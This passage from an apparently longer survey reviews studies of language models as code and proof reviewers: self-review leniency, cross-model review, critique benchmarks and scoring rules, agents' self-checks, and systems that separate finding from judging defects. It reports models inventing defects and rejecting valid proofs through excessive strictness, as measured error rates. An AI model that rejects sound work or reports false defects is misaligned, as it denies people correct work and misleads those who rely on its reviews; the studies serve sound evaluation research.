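If the original conversation makes a model lenient, a review in a fresh session should do better. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using 30 artifacts by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted defects like those in the experiment on repeated reviews. The model reviewed the artifacts under four conditions: once in the session that produced the artifact, twice in that session, in a fresh session with only the artifact, and in a fresh session with the artifact and the original request. Song ran each condition three times and scored it by F1.

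In the first version of the study, Song reported that fresh-session review beat a single same-session review, with a p-value of 0.008. That test used only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same session 25.7%. In the next two runs, the fresh session scored 25.0% and 23.7%. Song also wrote that the ranking held in all three runs, but the fresh session ranked highest only in the first run.

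While reusing the data, Song found a problem in the third same-session run. The script that wrote the result files already contained 92% of the run's descriptions of findings, word for word, so nobody could confirm that they were unedited output from the model. Without that run, the averages are 28.6% for the fresh session and 27.1% for the same session, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.26, compared with 0.043 if the run is included). The other same-model runs also lack raw output, so Song calls them unverified rather than clean.

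After the audit, the fresh-session review still scored higher than a repeated review in the same session, at 28.6% against 21.7% (p = 0.004). Song concludes that a second review is better in a fresh session. However, the instructions may explain part of the difference. In the experiment's script, the repeated reviewer was told that something might have been missed and that it should focus on parts it had not pointed out before. The second review averaged 5.5 findings, about as many as the first, so the score seems to cover only the new list. Directing the reviewer away from defects it had already reported would lower that score even if the session made no difference.

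In Song's data, the same-session reviewer found slightly more of the planted defects than the fresh one (28.3% against 27.1%), although a reviewer that is lenient toward its own artifact should overlook defects. The difference in false findings was larger, with 4.2 per artifact for the same-session reviewer against 3.1 for the fresh one, but Song did not test it. The model had inserted the planted defects in separate sessions from the one that reviewed them, so the study provides little evidence about how a model treats its own mistakes.

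### Replacing the reviewer with another model

A fresh session removes the conversation, but the judge still has the same training and may misread the same code. In October 2026, Song extended the experiment to reviewers from other companies, for a total of 900 sessions under ten conditions. The table gives the results for seven of the conditions, as percentages.

| Reviewer | What it could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
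|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original session | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review | Original session and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Artifact only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact and request | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact only | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact only | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact only | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

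GPT-5.4's best score, 32.3%, was not significantly above Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted defects, but its precision was lower, so the change of model did not reduce the share of false findings. (As before, findings about real defects that nobody had planted count as false.)

A different reviewer can add false findings. A keyword count attributed 187 of the 1,995 false findings from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, though nobody checked the count by hand. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently made because the reviewer had not learned about it.

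In fresh sessions, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted defects, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude (p = 0.006). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the artifacts where all the sessions had succeeded, they caught 52% against the mixed pair's 57%, and that gap was not significant. The mixed pair may have beaten the two Claude reviews only because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer.

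The reviewers also differed in other ways. GPT-5.4 worked through an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory it used. Some of Claude's reviews were in English, while the scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the defects. The 42.7% and 56.7% come from Claude's best run, which matched 56 planted defects. Its other two runs matched 37 and 29. When Song repeated the comparison on public data from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in models' answers, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

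Even a judge with no preference for its own model family can be too lenient to be useful. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses a panel of models to assess steps in other models' solutions. Removing the judge from a solver's own family changed the solver's score by at most 0.006. But each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it assessed, excluding one solver's responses. Replacing one of these judges with another would have prevented very few of these mistaken acceptances.

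### Tests by the builder and tests by a verifier

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small Python services from written specifications and write tests for them. A verifier, either the same model in a fresh context or GPT-5.5, then wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. The researchers planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services and counted how often each set of tests caught them over five runs.

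The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and the same-model verifier's tests caught 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults, did worse on one, and tied on the other 34 (p = 0.006). GPT-5.5 caught 85.1%, and it did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. Sion and April had registered both comparisons before running the study. Two of the three services and their faults came from models that were not under test, and the verifier still did better than the builder when only those two services were counted.

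These results support a fresh context, but not because the builder was lenient, since every program it delivered in all 15 runs was correct. In one service, for example, the specification tied a key that prevents duplicate payments to the user, not to the login session. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested it, so its tests would have passed a version that got it wrong. The verifier also did more work than the builder did on its tests. It used about 126,000 additional tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run and received altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch.

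GPT-5.5's result has a similar problem. Its verifier used about 70,000 tokens per run, little more than half as many, and Sion and April note that they cannot separate the effect of using a different provider from the effect of using a less capable verifier. Their study and Song's don't contradict each other, because in both the better results may have come from whichever model was better at the task, whether or not it was also the author.

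More checking produced more false alarms. Of the same-model verifier's tests, 0.7% were false positives, meaning that they failed on a correct program. If a release gate blocks a program whenever any test fails, even this low rate can block many correct programs. A suite of 100 tests would produce at least one false failure about half the time if the errors were independent. In Sion and April's corrected scoring, the same-model verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, while the builder's own tests would have blocked none.

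The original scoring was worse, at 14 of 15, because the researchers' software called every test without its arguments, and many valid tests failed for that reason alone. The builder received some of these failures as evidence against its code. In one run, it identified the missing arguments as the cause and left its program unchanged, and no false accusation led it to break a correct program in any run. This is encouraging but limited evidence that a model can reject false findings, because every program was correct and a builder that always defended its code would have done just as well.

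### Models judging their own findings

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) describes an experiment much more relevant to false defect reports. In it, 24 combinations of model and agent software each searched about 150 files of a production codebase twice. Every model then judged its own findings in a separate session. The prompt called for an adversarial review, in which the model had to trace the data through the code, construct a concrete attack, and name the specific protection if it rejected a finding.

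A model from a different family then reviewed new findings that had passed, and a working reproducer had to confirm them. Galea Curmi and Wilde put the findings rejected by 12 of the models through the same stages. Of the 1,232 reports these models had explicitly rejected, 680 (55%) described real defects, 541 were false and 11 stayed uncertain.

That overstates the loss, because models often rejected a duplicate of a finding they had kept. With duplicates merged within each run, the models kept 3,979 real defects and lost 455, or about 10%. A defect counts once for each model and run that found it. The published false report rates imply that the models also kept roughly 700 findings that were false or that the later review could not resolve.

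The section on probability theory had no estimate of the likelihood ratio, but these numbers allow a rough one. The models approved about 90% of their real findings and about 56% of their false ones, a ratio of 1.6. Self-judging raised precision from about 78% to 85%. In the running example, where false findings are much more common, the same ratio would raise precision from 15% to about 22%. The true ratio could be lower, because the 541 rejected false reports may include duplicates, or higher, because some of the unresolved findings may be real.

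Results differ widely between models, which the average does not show. The table's count of rejected false reports includes a few that a model dropped without a recorded verdict. The last two columns are estimates from the published rates.

| Model | Real defects kept | False reports rejected | False or unresolved findings kept | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 97% | 0 | about 24 | 1.0 |
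| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 3 | about 26 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93% | 43 | about 91 | 1.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 73 | about 110 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79% | 122 | about 75 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (0813) | 77% | 33 | about 13 | 2.8 |

Grok 4.6 rejected nine of its reports, all of which described real defects. GPT-5.6 Sol approved nearly everything it had found, true or false. Both models made few false findings, perhaps because the search prompt told them to look for protections before reporting anything. If so, the remaining false findings would be the ones most likely to fool the same model again. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected most of its false findings, and only 5.5% of the security findings it kept were false or unresolved. However, it also rejected more than a fifth of the real defects it had found. A model can evidently recognise many of its own false findings, at least in a separate session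 and with a demanding prompt.

Some of the apparent mistakes may come from a difference in definitions. The judging prompt limited approval to defects that were real and exploitable, while the later review also counted ordinary bugs as real. A model that followed its instructions and rejected a harmless bug would therefore be counted as having rejected a real defect. Models also did much of the later review, though there is firmer evidence for the new findings that reproducers confirmed.

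The severity labels in Song's cross-model study are a second, weaker measure of how well models assess their own findings. Claude rated 54.5% of its true findings and 28.2% of its false ones major or critical, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The other models gave those ratings to 70.0% of their true findings and 54.7% of their false ones, a ratio of 1.3. Keeping only the findings that Claude rated major or critical would therefore help a little but discard almost half of the true ones.

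### What would test leniency toward findings

Galea Curmi and Wilde's models always judged in a separate session, and no model judged another's raw findings. Their results therefore show how accurately models judge their own findings, but not whether a model favours a finding because it is its own. An experiment to test this would start with findings from several models' real searches, which people or reproducers had already sorted into true and false.

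Each model would then judge every finding, its own and the others', under the same instructions. It would judge each one once with the search conversation still in view, once in a fresh session with the finder's written argument, and once in a fresh session with only the claim and its location. When the finding came from another model, the experimenters would set up the first condition by presenting that model's conversation as the judge's own, as Khullar and colleagues did with patches. The experimenters would record approval of true and false findings separately.

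If judges approved fewer false findings once the conversation was removed, the conversation would be the likely cause of the extra approvals. If approvals fell only when the written argument was removed too, the cause would more likely be the argument. If, with both removed, a model still approved more of its own false findings than other judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency, the most likely cause would be that it repeats a misreading when it judges. Since every model would act as both finder and judge, the experimenters could also separate the effect of a judge's skill from the effect of its relation to the finder, which neither Song nor Sion and April could do.

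The main practical difficulty is that good finders make few false findings. To distinguish a 56% approval rate from 70% by the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 185 false findings in each of two separate groups, or fewer if every arrangement judged the same ones. GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 29 false findings in two scans of Galea Curmi and Wilde's codebase, so a test of the strongest models would need many more scans, preferably of different projects.

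## Benchmarks of critique and self-verification

An experiment like that needs a rule for scoring the judge's answers. Published benchmarks use several rules, which differ mainly in whether they deduct marks for reporting a defect that does not exist. Under one of the most common rules, a model can report such a defect and still get full marks.

### One rejection under five scoring rules

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's attempt to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The proof fails at step 9 because it argues that a shortest curve, if one exists, must be a circle, but never shows that one exists. Step 5 also contains a minor sign error.

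Suppose a second model rejects this proof because of step 0, which traces the curve with a smooth function whose speed is never zero. Its stated reason is that some smooth closed curves cannot be traced this way. All of them can, so the model has reported a defect that does not exist and missed the two real defects. The table gives the mark for this rejection under five rules, and the mark for the same objection if the rest of the proof had been valid.

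| What the benchmark scores | Mark for rejecting this proof | Mark if the proof had been valid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after self-correction | No loss, since the proof is wrong before and after | A loss only if the model's "repair" breaks the proof |
| The verdict | Full marks | No marks |
| The first faulty step | No marks | No marks |
| Findings matched to known defects | One false positive and two false negatives | One false positive |
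| Each finding, graded by an expert | One false positive, if the expert recognises it | One false positive, if the expert recognises it |

If only the verdict counts, this rejection gets the same score as one that found the gap at step 9. Asking for the first faulty step exposes the mistake here. But the first faulty step in this proof is step 5, so a model would get full marks for any objection to that step, however confused, even if it missed the gap at step 9. Kong and colleagues note that the earliest error in a proof is often a slip like this, which does not decide whether the proof works. Their experts therefore marked the first fatal error and any minor ones before it.

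Matching findings to known defects, as Song did with planted ones, means that an invented defect lowers precision. A benchmark that reports only recall does not penalize invented defects. An expert can catch an invented defect even in work with no planted defects, but only by working out that the claim is false, which can be slow.

Kong and colleagues combine several of these rules. A model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each review with the experts' notes and gives 1 point for finding every relevant error without a significant false claim. It gives 0.75 if the review finds the fatal error but misses a lesser one or adds a few minor false claims, 0.5 if only the verdict is right, and 0 if the verdict is wrong. The objection to step 0 would get 0.5, losing half a point for the invented defect. The grading model agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. Kong and colleagues also use these points as a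 reward in training.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: a criticism counts only if it includes evidence that a verifier can check and then upholds. For a claim that an answer is wrong, this could be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction. The model that objected to step 0 would have to produce a smooth closed curve that no such function can trace, but none exists. The rule is looser for claims that a justification is missing, which only have to locate the gap. The verifier then has to decide what the proof needed to include, as with the alleged omissions in medical notes.

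### Accuracy after self-correction

The best-known early result is from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Models answered a question, reviewed their own answer and then answered again, without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost about one point on the same problems, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 41.8% after two reviews. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review may push the model toward one of them.

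Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, which Huang and colleagues traced to the use of the true answers to decide when to stop revising. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on the everyday questions. The model never reviews a correct answer, so an invented fault cannot lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Even without that help, the score records only the net change in final answers. A model can invent a fault in a correct solution, rework the problem and reach the same answer, without any change in its accuracy. Steady accuracy therefore does not show that the reviews contained no false claims, although a fall in accuracy is good evidence that they did damage.

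Huang and colleagues also varied the wording of the review request, using 200 questions from each benchmark. Llama 2's initial accuracy on GSM8K was 62.0%. After one review, it fell to 43.5% with a prompt to find any serious problems, and to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. On the everyday questions, though, accuracy was lower after the prompt to verify (24.0%) than after the prompt to find problems (37.5%).

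### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two separate benchmarks named CriticBench score models' verdicts. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, built the earlier one from about 3,000 answers to mathematical, coding and factual questions. The model writes an analysis and then a verdict, but they score only the verdict, on the grounds that sound reasoning and correct final answers usually go together. The largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family judged 54% of the code answers correctly, barely better than chance.

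Luo, Lin and colleagues also had PaLM 2 models judge their own answers. Larger models did this better on mathematics, but on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, self-critique stayed near chance at every size. They suggest that a false belief misleads the model both when it answers and when it judges, while it may notice a calculation error on a second look. If so, a model should be worst at rejecting false findings that come from its own misconceptions, such as a wrong idea of what a library function does.

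The later benchmark, *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), uses 3,800 answers, of which 52% are wrong. It scores each model by F1 on the answers the model flags as wrong. Rejecting a correct answer lowers precision, but rejecting a wrong answer for the wrong reason still carries no penalty. The paper gives a score of 50.8 for random guessing, and the same calculation gives 68.1 for a critic that rejects everything. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4 scored 86.0 and the other 14 models scored between 26 and 64, so a critic that rejected everything would have ranked second.

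*When Verification Fails* (2026) measures how often models reject a wrong solution for an unrelated reason, which goes unnoticed when no one checks the reasons. It calls such a rejection a "lucky catch" and counts it as a false positive. When models checked solutions to graduate-level science questions, only 19 of the 75 rejections of wrong solutions named the real error. On problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, 30 of 117 did.

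The published counts for AIME imply that the verifier also rejected six correct solutions. Judged by verdicts alone, 117 of its 123 rejections were right, a precision of 95%. If a rejection must also name the real error, precision falls to 24%. The gap is much larger than in the code study by Lu and colleagues, where 30% of correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. But 173 of the 200 AIME solutions were wrong, so rejecting solutions at random would have given a precision of about 86.5% on verdicts alone.

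### Valid proofs that models reject

Kong and colleagues had eleven models review 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. People with doctoral training in mathematics had already assessed every proof. The main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs that a model accepts and the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. The last column is calculated from the two error rates.

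| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count | Balanced F1 on verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21% | 73% | 55% | 76 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 71% | 56% | 74 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 65% | 51% | 66 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6% | 49% | 39% | 64 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 38% | 35% | 54 | 1.5 |

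GPT-5.5 ranks first in the table by Balanced F1 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranks last, but their d′ values are nearly the same. They seem about equally able to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and GPT-5.5 rejects more of both. A rejection by Opus multiplies the odds that a proof is invalid by about 10, compared with 3.5 for GPT-5.5, so Opus would better suit someone with few invalid proofs and little time.

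GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. These false positives are closer to overstated findings than to invented ones. The experts' standard was also strict, since the scoring counts a proof with even one minor, repairable error as incorrect. Nie and colleagues would pass such a proof, so rejecting it would be a false positive in their study but not in Kong and colleagues' study.

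On a subset of 31 doctoral problems, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer valid ones (rank correlation −0.49). GPT-5.5 wrote the best proofs but rejected 47% of the valid proofs in that subset.

When reasons counted toward the score, the average on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points. GPT-5.5's score fell from 73% to 55%, so its correct rejections earned about 0.75 points each on average. This could mean that half of them missed the fatal error and the other half were perfect, or that nearly all found the fatal error but missed something smaller. The average doesn't show which is true, although the number of invented defects a reader would see differs greatly between the two cases.

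### Agents that run their own checks

Agents can now check a program by running it instead of only rereading it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each model attempted each of 89 tasks three times. Other models read the logs to find when the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded what its next checks showed. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

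In one task, an agent had to complete a proof in Coq, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its first version failed to compile, and the agent used the error message to find the faulty line and fix it. Agents ran some check of this kind after 99.5% of complete solutions. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 first solutions and omits the few checks with no usable result.

| First solution | Checks exposed an error | Checks exposed no error |
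|---|---|---|
| Wrong (681) | 418 | 263 |
| Correct (319) | 31 | 288 |

When a check exposed an error, the solution was wrong about 93% of the time, but when the checks exposed nothing, it was right only about 52% of the time. These agents therefore err mostly by missing defects in their own work, and false alarms are uncommon.

The 93% precision depends heavily on how many first solutions were wrong, which was 68%. The agents' checks raised an alarm on 61% of wrong solutions and about 10% of correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 6.3. With the same error rates and a 1% base rate, precision would be 6%. Precision differed between models for the same reason. Alarms were right 99% of the time for the small Qwen3.5-9B and 87% for GPT-5.5, but 88% of Qwen's first solutions were wrong, compared with 51% of GPT-5.5's. If GPT-5.5 had been wrong as often as Qwen, its alarms would have been right about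 98% of the time.

The study also doesn't test whether the exposed error was the one that made the solution fail. If a badly written test fails because of its own flaws, it still counts as a correct alarm whenever the solution happens to be wrong. A log also counts as exposing an error if a command's output contradicts the task, even if the agent at first overlooks the contradiction. The 93% therefore describes the checks more than the agent's judgement of them.

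Still, the agents improved after their first complete solution, from 32% correct to 57% on average, whereas Huang and colleagues' models got worse. The obvious explanation is that the agents had output from compilers and tests. Some of the gain may also come from finishing incomplete work, because an agent may have regarded its first complete solution as preliminary. Agents repaired 49% of the errors that their checks had correctly exposed.

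### Bugs caught and bugs invented

None of these scores distinguishes a review with one true finding from a review with one true finding and five false ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human grading to address this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on code. Contractors compared four critiques of the same program and rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught a particular bug they knew about and whether it included invented bugs or nitpicks.

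Longer critiques caught more bugs and were also more likely to contain invented ones. The researchers turned this into an adjustable setting. For each program they sampled 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + λ × number of passages criticised.

Raising λ increases the reward for each additional finding, so the model selects longer lists with more real bugs and more imaginary ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes the result as a trade-off between precision and recall that a user can configure. A single published recall or false positive rate therefore describes one setting of a critic, and two critics can be compared only if the benchmark reports both numbers for each.

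Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and often deleted some of them, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They did not catch every invented bug, because people can struggle to check an obscure claim. This was one reason the researchers planted bugs. Contractors agreed with one another more when they could compare the critiques against a description of a known bug.

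### When a "false positive" is a real bug

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, measured how far an incomplete list of known defects distorts the count of false positives. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, and collected 2,457 bugs already present that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the old code without its later history, although one covered only five projects. Gemini 3.5 Flash counted a finding as matching a listed bug if fixing either one would also fix the other. On pairs that experts had checked, its matches were 99% correct.

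The best recall was 20.8% and the best precision was 8.1%. The usual scoring treats every finding that matches nothing on the list as false, which makes more than nine findings in ten false. Paina and colleagues then gave 100 findings from each of nine models to a panel of models, which had to try to demonstrate each bug with a reproducer. The panel confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings. At that rate, about 7 of 100 typical findings match the list, 78 are real bugs that maintainers have not fixed, and 15 are false. The usual scoring would count 93 false positives, about six times as many.

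The panel's verdicts deserve some suspicion because all four judges were also among the finders and might share their misreadings. To check the panel, one of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing its verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 93% of the 131 findings that both could decide. At least one of them could not decide the other 49, more than a quarter of the sample. The 84% figure also excludes findings that the panel could not decide.

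Precision against the list also understates differences between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, 5% to 6% of findings matched the list, compared with about 7% to 8% for the other models. The panel judged 27% to 36% of the findings from those three models to be false, compared with 5% to 11% for the rest.

Maintainers seem in no hurry to fix most of the real bugs, and could accept that a finding is true without wanting it. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor of the bugs that maintainers will fix within five to ten years would have matched this list only 26% to 47% of the time, because many of those fixes haven't been made yet. The models matched it far less often. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' findings but only 9.9% of maintainers' fixes, while missing support for some kinds of input made up 7.7% of findings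 and 18.0% of fixes.

When GPT-5.6 Luna searched each project in a single session with a simple prompt, it reported 65 bugs in total, and 32% of them matched the list. Splitting the projects into 740 smaller searches with more context produced 2,774 findings and a match rate of 7%. Raising the model's effort from low to the highest setting more than tripled the findings, from 2,027 to 6,636, but left the match rate almost unchanged. The extra effort apparently produced more findings of the same kind, though the share of false ones may have changed, since the match rate does not measure it.

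The list contains mistakes. In a sample of 100 of its bugs, a researcher rejected 12 and a model rejected 17, with only six rejected by both. A finder that matches one of the wrong entries gets credit for a false positive.

### Planted and natural defects

Experimenters who plant defects know that at least those defects are real, but not whether findings about anything else in the same code are correct, as in Song's experiments. Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones, particularly if the insertion leaves an unusual line in otherwise consistent code. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to detect tampering in programs, and small models struggled.

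The planted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones, and more severe. This difference comes from how the researchers collected each set. The contractors tried to plant bugs that a model critic would miss at least one time in three, while the natural bugs were ones that a person had already noticed. Neither set represents the natural bugs that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones a reviewer is supposed to find. A list of bugs fixed later comes closer, since nobody had fixed them when the code was written, but it leaves out any bugs that maintainers overlooked or ignored.

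### What a sound test needs

A test needs items without defects, because otherwise a reviewer can score better just by being stricter. When Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier, extra training examples, most of them invalid proofs, raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 72% to 80%. A benchmark of only flawed proofs would have counted this as progress, but the share of valid proofs it rejected also rose, from 34% to 43%. Adding about 1,200 valid proofs to the training data lowered that share to 19%, and the verifier still rejected 77% of invalid proofs.

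A benchmark also needs many sound items to estimate precision well. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of defects and raises no false alarms on 100 sound functions. With 95% confidence, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. If 1% of functions in a real codebase are defective, its precision there could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. With no false alarms on 1,000 sound functions, the lower limit rises to about 75%. Repaired versions of buggy programs are convenient controls, but they may contain other bugs, so someone has to check any findings in them before counting those findings as false positives.

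The items should also be about as difficult as real ones. The earlier CriticBench favours convincing wrong answers, and Kong and colleagues discarded proofs that a model found trivial to judge. Both choices help separate strong models from weak ones, but they make the error rates a poor guide to everyday code. With realistic items, researchers can use a balanced test to calculate what precision would be if defects were rare, but they must assume that the reviewer would behave the same way in both conditions, and people do not always do so. Searching whole projects, as Paina and colleagues did, avoids this assumption.

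A benchmark should score each finding, including its location and cause, and its instructions should explicitly allow an empty list. Findings that match no known defect need a separate check, preferably with a reproducer and by someone who does not know which model made them. Those that remain undecided should have their own category.

Checking a sample this way is affordable, since Paina and colleagues' panel cost $772 for 900 findings, or 86 cents each. None of these benchmarks scores a model on how well it judges its own defect reports, but that sample could start such a test. It probably contains more than 100 false findings from nine models, and researchers could ask each model to judge the ones it reported.

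## Trials of systems that separate finding from judging

Several research groups and companies have built systems that separate finding defects from judging the findings. In some, the same model answers a second question in a new session. Others change what training rewards, or run the program to see whether the defect occurs. The published trials provide more evidence on how many false findings these steps remove than on how many real ones they lose.

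### Asking the same model a second question

Nie and colleagues built a system called OSVERIFY to check mathematical proofs. By default, one model does all the work, in separate requests:

1. The model divides the proof into two parts and divides each part again, unless it is too short to split.
2. For the whole proof and for each part, the model lists possible errors. Each entry must give the place, the mistake and its effect on the proof. The list may be empty.
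3. For each proposed error, the model starts again with the problem, the full proof and that one claim. It labels the error not real, minor or substantial, and does this 16 times.

A proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any of its proposed errors receives. OSVERIFY rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold, so one accepted finding is enough to reject a proof.

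One of the test proofs shows how easy the third step can be. The problem concerns a large rectangle cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The proof claims that every cut must run right across the large rectangle, because three rectangles would share a corner wherever a cut stopped short. A wide rectangle on top of two squares is a counterexample. The cut between the squares stops at the middle of the wide rectangle's lower side, where only the two squares have a corner. Thinking of this counterexample takes some effort, but checking it takes seconds. The experts who first graded the proof marked it as valid.

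The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. This rise does not measure how much easier the same decision becomes, because the two figures cover different items. The first covers 94 proofs of research-level problems, which people had labelled as valid or invalid. The second covers the proposed errors, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which of those were real and substantial.

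The AUROC of 0.90 is more useful on its own, as one of the few measurements of how well a model judges its own findings in a fresh context. By the conversion used earlier for GPT-5's patches, a judge with this AUROC would keep 43% of false findings if it kept 95% of real ones, and 6% if it kept 60%. In the running example, the first setting would give 28% precision and the second 65%, but the second would lose 36 of the 90 real defects.

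The main trial scores each method by the share of invalid proofs it rejects, and allows each method to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid proofs. The rival method, voting, has the model judge the whole proof 16 times and counts the votes to reject. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b.

| Test set | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with a trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
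| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

If one candidate proof in 100 were valid, an expert would, at the Putnam100 rates, read about 65 candidates for each valid proof with voting, 32 with OSVERIFY and 12 with the trained judge.

The sets contain only 35 to 50 valid proofs each, so the 5% limit allows one or two wrong rejections. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same proofs they scored. In a separate test on Putnam100, they set the threshold using 100 other valid proofs. With a 5% target, OSVERIFY required all 16 votes to accept a finding, and it rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because even a unanimous vote to reject did not meet the target. With a 10% target, voting rejected 17 invalid proofs and OSVERIFY rejected 47.

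The threshold has to be strict because the judge assesses several findings per proof and could be wrong about any of them. On Hard2Verify, the model proposed about 3.4 errors per proof. If it proposed as many for valid proofs, and the judge's mistakes were independent, the judge could accept at most 1.5% of false findings without exceeding the 5% limit.

Another comparison, unlike the one in the table, gave each method equal compute. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 proof and the same 5% limit, voting rejected 41% of invalid proofs, OSVERIFY 86% and the version with the trained judge 95%. Voting did no better with 64 votes than with 16. However, Nie and colleagues picked the best setting for each compute budget after seeing the results, and OSVERIFY had more settings to choose from. The budgets also exclude the compute used for training.

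This comparison changes the search as well as the judging, so it does not isolate the benefit of a separate judge. The best evidence for that benefit comes from adding OSVERIFY's judge to an existing method that checks proofs block by block. On Hard2Verify, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 90% to 94% with the 5% limit, and from 0% to 93% when the method was not allowed to reject any valid proof. The 0% result implies that, without the judge, false accusations against a few valid proofs scored as high as correct accusations against invalid ones.

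In these trials, a defect is lost when an invalid proof passes. OSVERIFY with the untrained judge passed about 25 of the 59 invalid proofs in FirstProof-Eval at the 5% limit. On Hard2Verify, where about 15% passed, Nie and colleagues say the judge had already reached the limit set by the search, so nearly all the missed errors were ones the model had never proposed. They give no such breakdown for the other sets.

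The judge's training set contained 1,687 proposed errors. Every error proposed against a valid proof counted as false or minor. An error proposed against an invalid proof counted as substantial if the untrained judge, given the reference answer for this labeling, classified it as substantial in at least three of five tries. Training helped most on Putnam100, whose problems resemble much of the training data. It added four points on the research problems and nothing on Hard2Verify.

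Nie and colleagues also ran OSVERIFY with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision. This is weak evidence about precision because there is no count of the accusations that experts dismissed.

There is less evidence for this kind of separate judge on code. *Chiral Analysis of Smart Contracts* (2026) describes a strict validator for possible flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The validator checks whether the cited evidence exists in the source and whether another path through the program repairs the problem. It cut 101 groups of findings to 44. Manual review found some individual findings that it had wrongly rejected, but no clear case in which it had lost an underlying flaw altogether.

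### Reviewing the bug report

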